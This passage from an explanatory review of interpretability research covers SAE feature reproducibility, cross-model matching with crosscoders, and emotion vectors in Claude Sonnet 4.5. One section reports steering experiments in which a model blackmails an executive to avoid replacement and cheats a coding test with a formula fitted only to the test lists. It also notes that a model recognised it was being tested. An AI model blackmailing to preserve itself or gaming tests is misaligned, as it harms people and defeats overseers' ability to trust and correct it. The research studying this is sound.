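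Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on a synthetic example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 pointed in general directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. The researchers added up eight features at a time to make artificial activations, then trained TopK SAEs on them with different seeds. The 80 general features reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself much better than chance.

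A theorem that Song and colleagues adapted from earlier work on sparse coding helps explain the result. It relies on the spark condition, under which no two different combinations of at most k features add up to the same vector. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and both perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data with k features at a time, then they contain the same directions apart from order and scale. Twenty directions in a plane violate the condition when k is 2 or more, since any one of them is a combination of two others. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

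The evidence from GPT-2 fits the explanation but is less clear-cut. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in equally large samples, unstable features effectively used about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while stable ones used about 620. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as that run's own. This comparison is most informative for small numbers of dimensions, because a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

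To apply the idea to one missing feature, a researcher has to specify a small subspace in advance. A dictionary of 16,384 features normally spans all 768 dimensions, so any direction is a combination of its features.

Dictionaries can also differ between runs because they are too large. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true ones. After matching, each dictionary had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but two dictionaries had a mean of only 0.77 with each other. Each SAE had learned several good versions of some true features, which differed between runs. If a feature in such a dictionary had no match in another run, that would be weak evidence against it.

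### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much data an SAE needs before its features become reproducible. They trained reference SAEs on activations from 500 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of that data. They used the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose, which counts two features as a match only if they are paired by both their encoder and decoder weights, with both cosine similarities above 0.7. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, an SAE variant that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens.

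| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Strict matches | Shortfall in recovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.007 |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.002 |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.002 |

Recovered loss measures how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It is 1 if the model does as well as before and 0 if it does as badly as when the activations are set to zero. The last column shows how far the smaller SAEs fell below the reference, averaged over several settings. With 1% of the data, the SAE preserved predictions almost as well as the reference, but hardly any of its features matched. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same features.

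The second column is weaker evidence than it looks, because agreement on a partner only shows that no other assignment gave a higher total. In one pair where the encoder and decoder agreed, with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the label in the small SAE was about medical topics such as cancer, and the label in the reference was about mathematical expressions and code.

Some of the agreement may also come from a shared starting point. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely with independent seeds and at least 16,384 features, so these SAEs probably started from the same random weights. If so, even 29% may overestimate what independent runs would share. Paulo and Belrose had earlier learned from Google DeepMind that it used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and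 they suspect that a previous success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on this.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when more data would make the features agree. It compares an SAE trained on all of a data set with one trained on a fixed random fraction of it, and has four conditions:

1. Both runs use the same SAE design, preprocessing and loss, and the same weighting of the data.
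2. As the data grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations, for all possible SAEs at once.
3. Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. All SAEs with the lowest population loss have the same features, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

Under these conditions, the difference between the two sets of features shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. The proof starts from a bound on how far a trained SAE's population loss R(θ̂) can be above the lowest possible value R*:

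R(θ̂) − R* ≤ 2a + η

Here a is the largest gap between sample loss and population loss for any SAE, and η is how far the trained SAE's sample loss is above the minimum. Conditions 2 and 3 make both terms shrink. By condition 4, an SAE whose features are more than ε from the ideal ones has an excess loss of at least Δ(ε) > 0. Once 2a + η is smaller than Δ(ε), the features must be within ε of the ideal ones. This holds for both SAEs, so their features also approach each other.

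The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and real SAEs may well violate its last two conditions. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local minima, so training can stop at different solutions. That would break condition 3. If several sets of axes describe a subspace equally well, condition 4 fails and more data won't help. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

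### Making dictionaries more reproducible

One way to get more reproducible features is to use the simplest type of SAE, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3% of its features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK at a similar number of active features. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variance instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible, as did Ghosh and colleagues.

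Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK SAEs reaching a mean matched cosine of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Their ReLU SAEs had more features that almost never fired, which lowered the average. They chose the settings for each type of SAE by how consistent its final runs were, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

Another approach is to penalize large SAE weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Among the features that survived training, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived at the sparsity level where survivors were counted, so the number of shared features may have risen only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a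 smaller dictionary. Training a small SAE without the penalty would test this.

Researchers can also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and almost the same reconstruction quality. Its mean label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while results on two tests of targeted edits got slightly worse. This seems the most useful remedy for someone who can train several SAEs. The high reappearance probabilities in the pooled dictionary are not new evidence for its features, because the procedure selected the features for that property.

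The largest improvement comes from a method for image models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) required every feature direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations, which they summarised with 32,000 cluster centres. On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the mean matched cosine between runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, and the share of variance captured stayed at about 89%.

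That comparison may make the method look better than it is. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, every dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres, so if all runs used the same centres, they also started with the same dictionary. The archetypal features are also more similar to one another, which makes high cosines easier to get. Their stable rank, which roughly counts the dimensions that a dictionary mainly uses, was 6 instead of 142. The method also recovered known objects from artificial collages more accurately, scoring 94% on DINOv2 compared with 81% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

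### A useful decomposition, or a stable core?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space rather than a complete list of the features that a model uses. On this view, another SAE could divide the space differently and be equally useful. They found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, whereas we would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were converging on a single correct list. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that learn to solve physics equations and found a mean matched cosine of only about 0.35 between two SAEs with different seeds. It similarly interprets the two SAEs as different but equally valid decompositions.

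Song and colleagues reply that a suitable SAE can reach high consistency if it is trained carefully, and that even a decomposition valued only for its usefulness is more useful if its parts are stable. They want researchers to report a consistency score alongside reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support a position between the two, in which a core set of features is stable and, for the rest, only the subspace is reproducible.

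The stable core seems to describe the GPT-2 results better. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, which would be hard to explain if every division of the space were equally good. But stability may only show that this kind of SAE reliably finds a feature, and which features belong to the core depends on the cutoff. For Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, Ghosh and colleagues counted 18% strict matches at a cutoff of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3, all with 50 million training tokens.

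The two readings lead to different advice only for some uses of a dictionary. Someone who steers a model with one feature can estimate how likely that feature is to reappear and ignore the other features. Someone who wants an inventory of everything the model represents has a harder problem. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features could show that a model will never lie. A single dictionary can't show this, because a feature for lying could be missing from it and appear in the next one, as happened with the Supreme Court feature.

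## Do separately trained models contain the same feature?

Two SAEs for the same layer of one model describe the same activation space, so the cosine between their directions is meaningful. Separately trained models don't share an activation space. One may use 768 numbers per activation vector and the other 2,304, and the cosine is undefined for vectors with different numbers of entries. Even if both use 768, the tenth number in one model has no special connection to the tenth in the other, so a cosine of 0.9 between two of their features wouldn't be evidence that the features match.

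Researchers compare features across models in two ways. They can find each model's features separately and then pair the ones that fire on the same inputs. They can also train one dictionary on several models at once, so that every feature has a direction in each model.

### Matching features by when they fire

A feature's activations on a long text form a list with one number per token. If two models process the same text and split it into the same tokens, their lists line up, and a researcher can correlate any feature of one model with any feature of the other.

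As a simple case, take a million tokens and two features that are either on or off. Each fires on 10,000 tokens, or 1%, and they coincide on 5,000. Their correlation is

r = (0.005 − 0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

The numerator is the share of tokens on which both features fire, minus the share expected by chance. The denominator is the variance of either feature.

A correlation of 0.50 can mean that two features half agree, or that one is a special case of the other. If the second feature fires on only 2,500 tokens, all of them among the first feature's 10,000, r is again about 0.50. The first feature might then track dogs and the second poodles.

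The search also keeps the best of many thousand candidates, and the best can have a high correlation by chance. Suppose the text has only 30,000 tokens and every feature fires on three of them at random. Each candidate has about a 9 in 30,000 chance of sharing a token with our feature. Among 32,768 candidates, about ten will share one, and each of those will have a correlation of 0.33. The search would therefore find a seemingly good match for a rare feature even if nothing in the other model corresponded to it.

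To see how high the best match gets by chance, a researcher can shuffle the token order for one model and repeat the search. A stricter baseline replaces the second model's SAE with random directions. Activations along these directions still depend on the text, so this baseline also measures how much agreement arises because both models process the same words.

### From shared neurons to shared SAE features

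Researchers first used this method on neurons. In 2015, Li and colleagues matched neurons between image networks that had the same design but different seeds. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues looked for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same regions of an image in different vision models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that the other models had neurons that fired on the same inputs.

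This low share may reflect how models use neurons more than which concepts they represent. If each model spreads its concepts over neurons differently, two models can represent the same concepts without having any neurons in common. This problem should affect SAE features less.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared pairs of related models, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. They then dropped feature pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same match. About 20% of the feature pairs usually remained.

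They next checked whether the remaining features have the same arrangement in both models. If "Monday" lies closer to "Tuesday" than to "river" in one dictionary, the same should hold in the other. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds the weighted sums of coordinates in each space that correlate most strongly across the paired features, then averages these correlations. The average was 0.70 for middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, against 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. Another measure, which compares all the distances between features, gave only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. The arrangements are clearly related but not identical.

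The result also depended on the concept. Features for countries had similar arrangements in the two Pythia models, with an SVCCA score of 0.72, compared with 0.14 for random pairs. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the score for countries was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, but the difference was not significant with only 21 features.

The 20% isn't an estimate of how many features two models share, because the filters discard some real matches, such as a feature for full stops that both models have, and may let chance matches through. Lan and colleagues used only 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, so rare features could easily be matched by chance, as in the example above. The keyword filter may not catch these matches, because two features that fire together on one token share that token. The comparison with random pairings is better evidence, since a set of mostly accidental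 pairs would not have scored 0.70.

As a further control, they trained SAEs on a Pythia-70M with random weights in every layer except the embedding and compared them with SAEs for the trained model. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters. The SAEs in this control had seen much less data than the public ones, so the fair comparison is with the 2 to 4% of pairs that SAEs of this kind kept in other experiments, rather than 20%.

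### A Transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer Transformer, with Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model with a newer design. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token, whereas Mamba carries information forward in a fixed-size running summary. Both models learned from the same text, the Pile, and use the same tokens.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, then ran a million tokens through them. They scored each Pythia feature by its highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer. To see how much of the disagreement comes from the architecture, they repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

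| Where they searched for a partner | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| An SAE with random directions | below 0.2 |

Perfect agreement would give a correlation of 1, and Mamba falls 0.319 short. Retraining the SAE accounts for 0.194 of this gap and retraining the model for another 0.081, which leaves only 0.044 for the change of architecture. This probably understates the effect of architecture a little. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search had twice as many candidates, and more candidates raise the best correlation.

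For more than 60% of the Pythia features, the correlation with the best partner in Mamba differed by less than 0.05 from the correlation with the best partner in the second Pythia model. More than a quarter had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. When Wang and colleagues compared neurons instead of SAE features, the average correlation was 0.291, against 0.078 for the random baseline. So models with few universal neurons may still share many features.

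The positions of the matches are further evidence that the models share features. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia usually had its best match near layer 12 of Mamba, and both layers are about halfway through their models. The search did not favour matches at the same relative depth, so accidental matches would not be expected to line up this way.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that two features have the same meaning, and a lower one doesn't rule it out. In one pair, both features respond to the phrase "more or less". In another, the Pythia label describes particular kinds of intellectual works, while the Mamba label describes long words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues noticed that correlation depends partly on how complex a feature is, so they suggest measuring how much lower a Pythia feature's correlation is with Mamba than with the second Pythia model. A complex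 feature should be harder to match in both.

Shared training text and shared tokens could still account for some of the matches, because the design varies neither.

### Matching across pictures and captions

Pictures and text share no tokens, but a picture and its caption can serve as one shared input. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, used such pairs to compare 21 encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into vectors. Some were trained only on images, such as DINOv2, some only on text, such as BERT, and others were the image and text halves of models like CLIP and SigLIP2.

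They extended Wang and colleagues' score by giving more weight to features with a large total activation. If ρᵢ is the best correlation of feature i and Sᵢ is its activation summed over the whole data set, the score is

Σᵢ Sᵢ ρᵢ / Σᵢ Sᵢ

The table gives the average scores for ten large encoders on about 118,000 images and captions from COCO, a standard collection.

| Features from | Partners in | All layers | Last layer only |
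|---|---|---|---|
| image encoders | other image encoders | 0.463 | 0.265 |
| text encoders | other text encoders | 0.367 | 0.249 |
| image encoders | text encoders | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| text encoders | image encoders | 0.168 | 0.173 |

Searching only the last layer lowers agreement within a medium but not between media. This suggests that most of what image and text encoders share is in their last layers, especially since searching one layer gives far fewer candidates. The cross-media scores are low enough to need a baseline with shuffled captions, so their differences are easier to interpret than their size.

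Training two encoders to agree doesn't seem to make their features match. SigLIP2's image and text encoders were trained together, yet they scored only 0.171 in one direction and 0.050 in the other. BERT and DINOv2 were trained separately and scored 0.177 and 0.233. The modality split could explain this, because two encoders can give matching outputs while their SAEs use different features for the same concept.

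Cornet and colleagues also looked for features in CLIP's image encoder that correlate strongly with features in other image encoders trained with text, but not with features in encoders trained only on images. They scored each feature by squaring its lowest correlation with the first group, subtracting the square of its highest correlation with the second, and multiplying the result by the feature's total activation. A feature with correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 would score 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 times its total activation.

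Among the top 1%, one feature fired on horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis, which look different but are all things people ride. Another fired on elephants, zebras and giraffes, whereas features for zebras alone did not score highly. These things are more alike in how people talk about them than in how they look, so it makes sense that only encoders trained with text would share the features. This doesn't explain every feature in the group, because some fired on photographs that look old, which is a visual property.

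### One dictionary for several models

When researchers train a separate SAE for each model and then match the features, they can find a pair only if both SAEs have learned the feature, and even two SAEs for the same model often learn different ones. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by training one dictionary of 6,144 features for three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the dictionary, so feature 100 in one model is by construction feature 100 in the others.

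At each training step, they pick one model i at random and encode its activations h⁽ⁱ⁾ for a batch of images:

z = TopK(W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ (h⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

They then use z to reconstruct the activations of every model j on the same images, and add up the errors:

L = Σⱼ ‖h⁽ʲ⁾ − W_dec⁽ʲ⁾ z‖

If a training step starts from DINOv2, z must contain enough information to predict how SigLIP and ViT respond to the same pictures. Thasarathan and colleagues found features that fire in all three models for colours, simple shapes, object parts and whole objects.

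In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did something similar for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers cut it into stretches that end at the same place for all four. In half of the training steps, they selected the 128 active features by adding up the models' normalised scores. In the other half, they used only the scores from one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

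The loss adds the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own features to the error in reconstructing them from another model's features. The shared dictionary captured 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs. This drop of 2.8 percentage points is acceptable if one label can then serve four models.

The crosscoder is an older design that dates back to work by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024. It averages the feature scores from two models and uses the highest-scoring features to reconstruct both models' activations.

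### Does joint training create the match?

All these methods reward a feature for being useful in more than one model, so they can create a correspondence that wasn't there before. Suppose DINOv2 has a feature for dogs and ViT has only one for fur. Whenever the shared dog feature fires, ViT's decoder has to predict ViT's activations, and the best direction for doing so is roughly the average difference that dogs make to them. That difference exists even if ViT has no dog feature, and here it would point mostly towards fur. Finding a direction in every model is therefore weak evidence that each model represents the concept.

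Measurements by Ognev and colleagues help to estimate the size of this effect. In an early version of their setup, they removed the part of the loss that makes one model's activations reconstruct another's. The typical correlation of a feature between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a feature's 50 strongest positions in the text that all four models agreed on fell from 20 to 10. That term therefore caused part of the agreement, but even without it, the models had to use the same active features during training.

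Training a separate SAE on each model removes any pressure for the features to match. When Ognev and colleagues paired features from separate SAEs after training, each pair typically had 15 of their 50 strongest positions in common. With the shared dictionary the overlap was 37, and chance would give almost zero. The overlap of 15 is good evidence that the models had something in common before anyone trained a shared dictionary, although the researchers chose the pairs for their high correlations.

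The increase from 15 to 37 is harder to interpret. Separate SAEs can divide the same activations in different ways, and joint training may make them all use the same division. Or the shared dictionary may include directions that help predict another model's activations but don't matter much in the model they come from. Adding an untrained network to the group would be a useful control.

Measured agreement also depends on whether the active features are selected jointly for all the models or separately for each. With SPARC, an earlier method, the models typically shared 34 of a feature's 50 strongest positions under joint selection, but none under separate selection. Ognev and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to Gemma, which used only about a quarter of the dictionary when its features were selected separately. Their own method scored 33.5 under joint selection and 31.5 under separate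 selection, so an evaluation that used only joint selection would have made SPARC look slightly better.

Comparing what the features mean is a more independent check, because the loss doesn't use labels. Ognev and colleagues report that a single label fits all four models for 88 of 90 selected features, and that the labels were written without knowing which model the examples came from. This is encouraging, but a broad label such as "animals" could also fit a dog feature in one model and a fur feature in another, so testing on near misses would be stricter.

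Another check uses a direction that the shared dictionary hasn't learned. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a type of crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used a separate method to find a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic, or excessively flattering. Its cosine with every crosscoder feature was at most 0.38. They took the shared features most similar to this direction, averaged the matching Qwen directions with the same weights, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This would be hard to explain if the pairs of directions were only a product of the loss.

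### Features found in only one model

A standard crosscoder is biased against features that exist in only one model. A shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error of both models while taking up one of the limited places for active features, whereas an exclusive one reduces the error of only one. Researchers usually look for exclusive features after training by comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions, d_A and d_B:

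R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and 1 means it contributes only to model A. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama averaged 0.89. A feature with that value still contributes to both models, but its direction in Llama is about eight times as long as its direction in Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the design to reserve part of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It reconstructs each model from that model's own features and the shared ones. Because the features set aside for Llama are not used to reconstruct Qwen, training does not push them to become shared.

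With 5% of the dictionary set aside as exclusive, they found a Qwen feature that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering positively on the feature made it produce propaganda, and steering negatively made it give a more truthful answer. Narrower Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and the claim that China sets "debt traps" for other countries. One Llama feature made the model assert that America is superior to other countries.

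To test whether these features were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They sent each feature's direction through the map, steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All of the political features got the highest exclusivity score, which means the map did not transfer their effect. They also steered on the two main features with prompts about other countries. The models still wrote about China and America, so general labels such as "propaganda" or "national pride" would have been too broad.

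An exclusive feature is one with no matching direction in the other model, though that model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can write about the Chinese Communist Party, but it may spread that knowledge over several features or have no single direction that turns the party's viewpoint on and off.

The new design sets aside a fixed share of the dictionary for exclusive features, so training will fill that share even if the models hardly differ. On synthetic data with known concepts, it found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features in real models don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen.

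The exclusive features also vary with the seed. The CCP feature appeared in all three runs that used the 5% setting, but the American one appeared in only two. A second comparison found a similar CCP feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but this is only weak confirmation because that model builds on Qwen3-8B.

A small text sample can also make a feature look specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues called a feature specific if only one of their four models used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. When they increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the specific features stayed specific, 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model.

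### Changing the causes on purpose

Comparisons between existing models can't show why features match, because the models differ in many ways at once and also have much in common. For *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own models with about 300 million parameters and varied the data, architecture and training algorithm. They studied how the models represent the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token.

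Language models often represent numbers partly by patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. To detect these, Fu and colleagues treated the vectors e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on as a signal and computed its Fourier transform:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

A spike at ν = 1/10 means that the vectors contain a pattern with a period of 10. Every model examined had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, including Transformers, other kinds of language model and older, simple word vectors, so by this measure the models agree almost perfectly.

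The obvious label for the pattern is "last digit", so the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from a number's vector. They scored the probe with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. With ten possible digits, a κ of 85% means about 87% of answers are correct. The table shows the results for models trained on the same 10 billion tokens with two training algorithms, AdamW and Muon.

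| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| LSTM | near 0 | – |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs, and the LSTM is an older one. The LSTM had a stronger spike at period 10 than the Transformer, but the probe did barely better than guessing on the LSTM. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, largely fixed this. Mamba-2 did best with the AdamW optimizer and the Transformer with Muon, so comparing the architectures under only one optimizer could have been misleading.

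A model can have the spike even when a probe can't read the digit. Suppose one coordinate has the values 0, 1, 100, 101, 200 and 201 for the numbers 0 to 5. Each odd number's value is exactly 1 higher than that of the even number before it, which creates a pattern with a period of 2. But no threshold separates odd from even, because the values within each group differ by far more than 1. Fu and colleagues prove that the probe cannot work without a spike, but that it can remain close to guessing however strong the spike is.

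They also traced the source of the spikes. A list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to those frequencies, a Transformer still developed the spikes, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. So the agreement between models came largely from the statistics of the text, and it would have appeared just as strong if the last digit had not been readable from any of them.

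The models needed more informative data to represent the digit well. When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between texts, so that they no longer fitted the surrounding words, κ fell from 85.4% to 28.8%. When they kept the numbers in place but limited each training sequence to one, κ was 45.0%, and it rose to 77.2% when they allowed up to eight. The models evidently learn about digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

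The periods can depend on how people write numbers. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers only on addition. When the sums had up to nine digits and each number took several tokens, both algorithms led to the same periods and almost perfect probes. When every number fitted in one token, the patterns differed between algorithms and seeds, and the probes stayed near chance. When they trained on longer sums in other bases, base 15 gave readable patterns for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while base 16 gave none.

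## Do emotion concepts look the same in different models?

Claims that models share features are harder to test with emotion labels than with something anyone can check, such as a number's last digit, because no rule determines whether a passage is about fear or dread. Several groups studied emotion labels in 2026, using closely related methods on different models, so we can follow these labels from the first large study through the attempts to replicate it.

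### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that correspond to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. They then ran the stories through the model and computed a vector for each emotion in three steps:

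1. Average the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all stories for one emotion, and subtract the mean over all emotions.
3. Take the directions that account for half of the variation in activations on neutral dialogues, and remove them from the vector.

This is a version of the difference-of-means method, so the vector could also track the stories' vocabulary. A story about fear may well contain "trembling" even if the prompt bans "afraid".

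To test whether the vectors only track vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts that change in meaning but hardly in wording. In one of them, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions. This rules out vocabulary as the explanation, but the vector could still be tracking a related concept such as danger, which would give the same result.

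They also compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. In early layers, the vector responded to the emotion word in both cases. In later layers, its activation fell to almost zero for the negated version. So the same label can be right for a vector in one layer and wrong in another. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

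On twelve messages that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who forgot their mother's birthday, the vectors generally matched the intended emotions. But the "loving" vector was active on all twelve, including one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activations just before the model's reply and think the "loving" activation reflects the caring answer the model was about to give.

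The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, so they don't stay active just because a character remains sad. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues, including some in which speakers hid their emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of cases, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it activated most strongly on passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

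### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model with the vectors in two tests of misbehaviour. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the coding test, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method can, but it can cheat with a formula that works only for the regularly spaced lists in the test. The steering strength was 5% of the typical length of the model's activation vectors.

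| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so steering towards "desperate" does more than make the model more negative. In one coding transcript, steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat, but its text showed no sign of desperation.

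The vectors also affected the model's stated preferences among 64 activities. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and steering with that vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rank. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the vector's correlation with preference.

Sofroniew and colleagues call such behaviour "functional emotions", meaning that the model acts as a person might under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to do so. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A model that predicts stories needs some representation of fear to write about frightened characters, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, of fictional characters and of the assistant that the model plays. The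 label "afraid" means that the concept of fear is relevant at this point in the text.

### Comparing tables of distances

Separately trained models don't share an activation space, so researchers compare how the emotions are arranged within each model. They compute the cosine distance between the vectors for every pair of emotions, which gives one table of distances per model. They then check whether the pairs rank in the same order, from closest to furthest apart, in both models' tables.

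Here are made-up distances for four emotions, with each pair's rank in brackets.

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| afraid, nervous | 0.2 (1) | 0.5 (1) |
| afraid, sad | 0.7 (2) | 0.8 (3) |
| nervous, sad | 0.8 (3) | 0.7 (2) |
| nervous, happy | 1.2 (4) | 1.0 (4) |
| afraid, happy | 1.3 (5) | 1.1 (5) |
| sad, happy | 1.5 (6) | 1.2 (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then

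ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Only two pairs differ in rank, each by one place, so ρ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. The distances differ too, but ρ depends only on their order.

In the single-author preprint *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used this method on the base and instruction-tuned versions of six small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, twelve models in all. Jeong gave each model the same short passages about 21 emotions (one of them "neutral"), which make 210 pairs of emotions. For each model, Jeong took the activation at the last token of each passage, using the layer that separated the emotions best.

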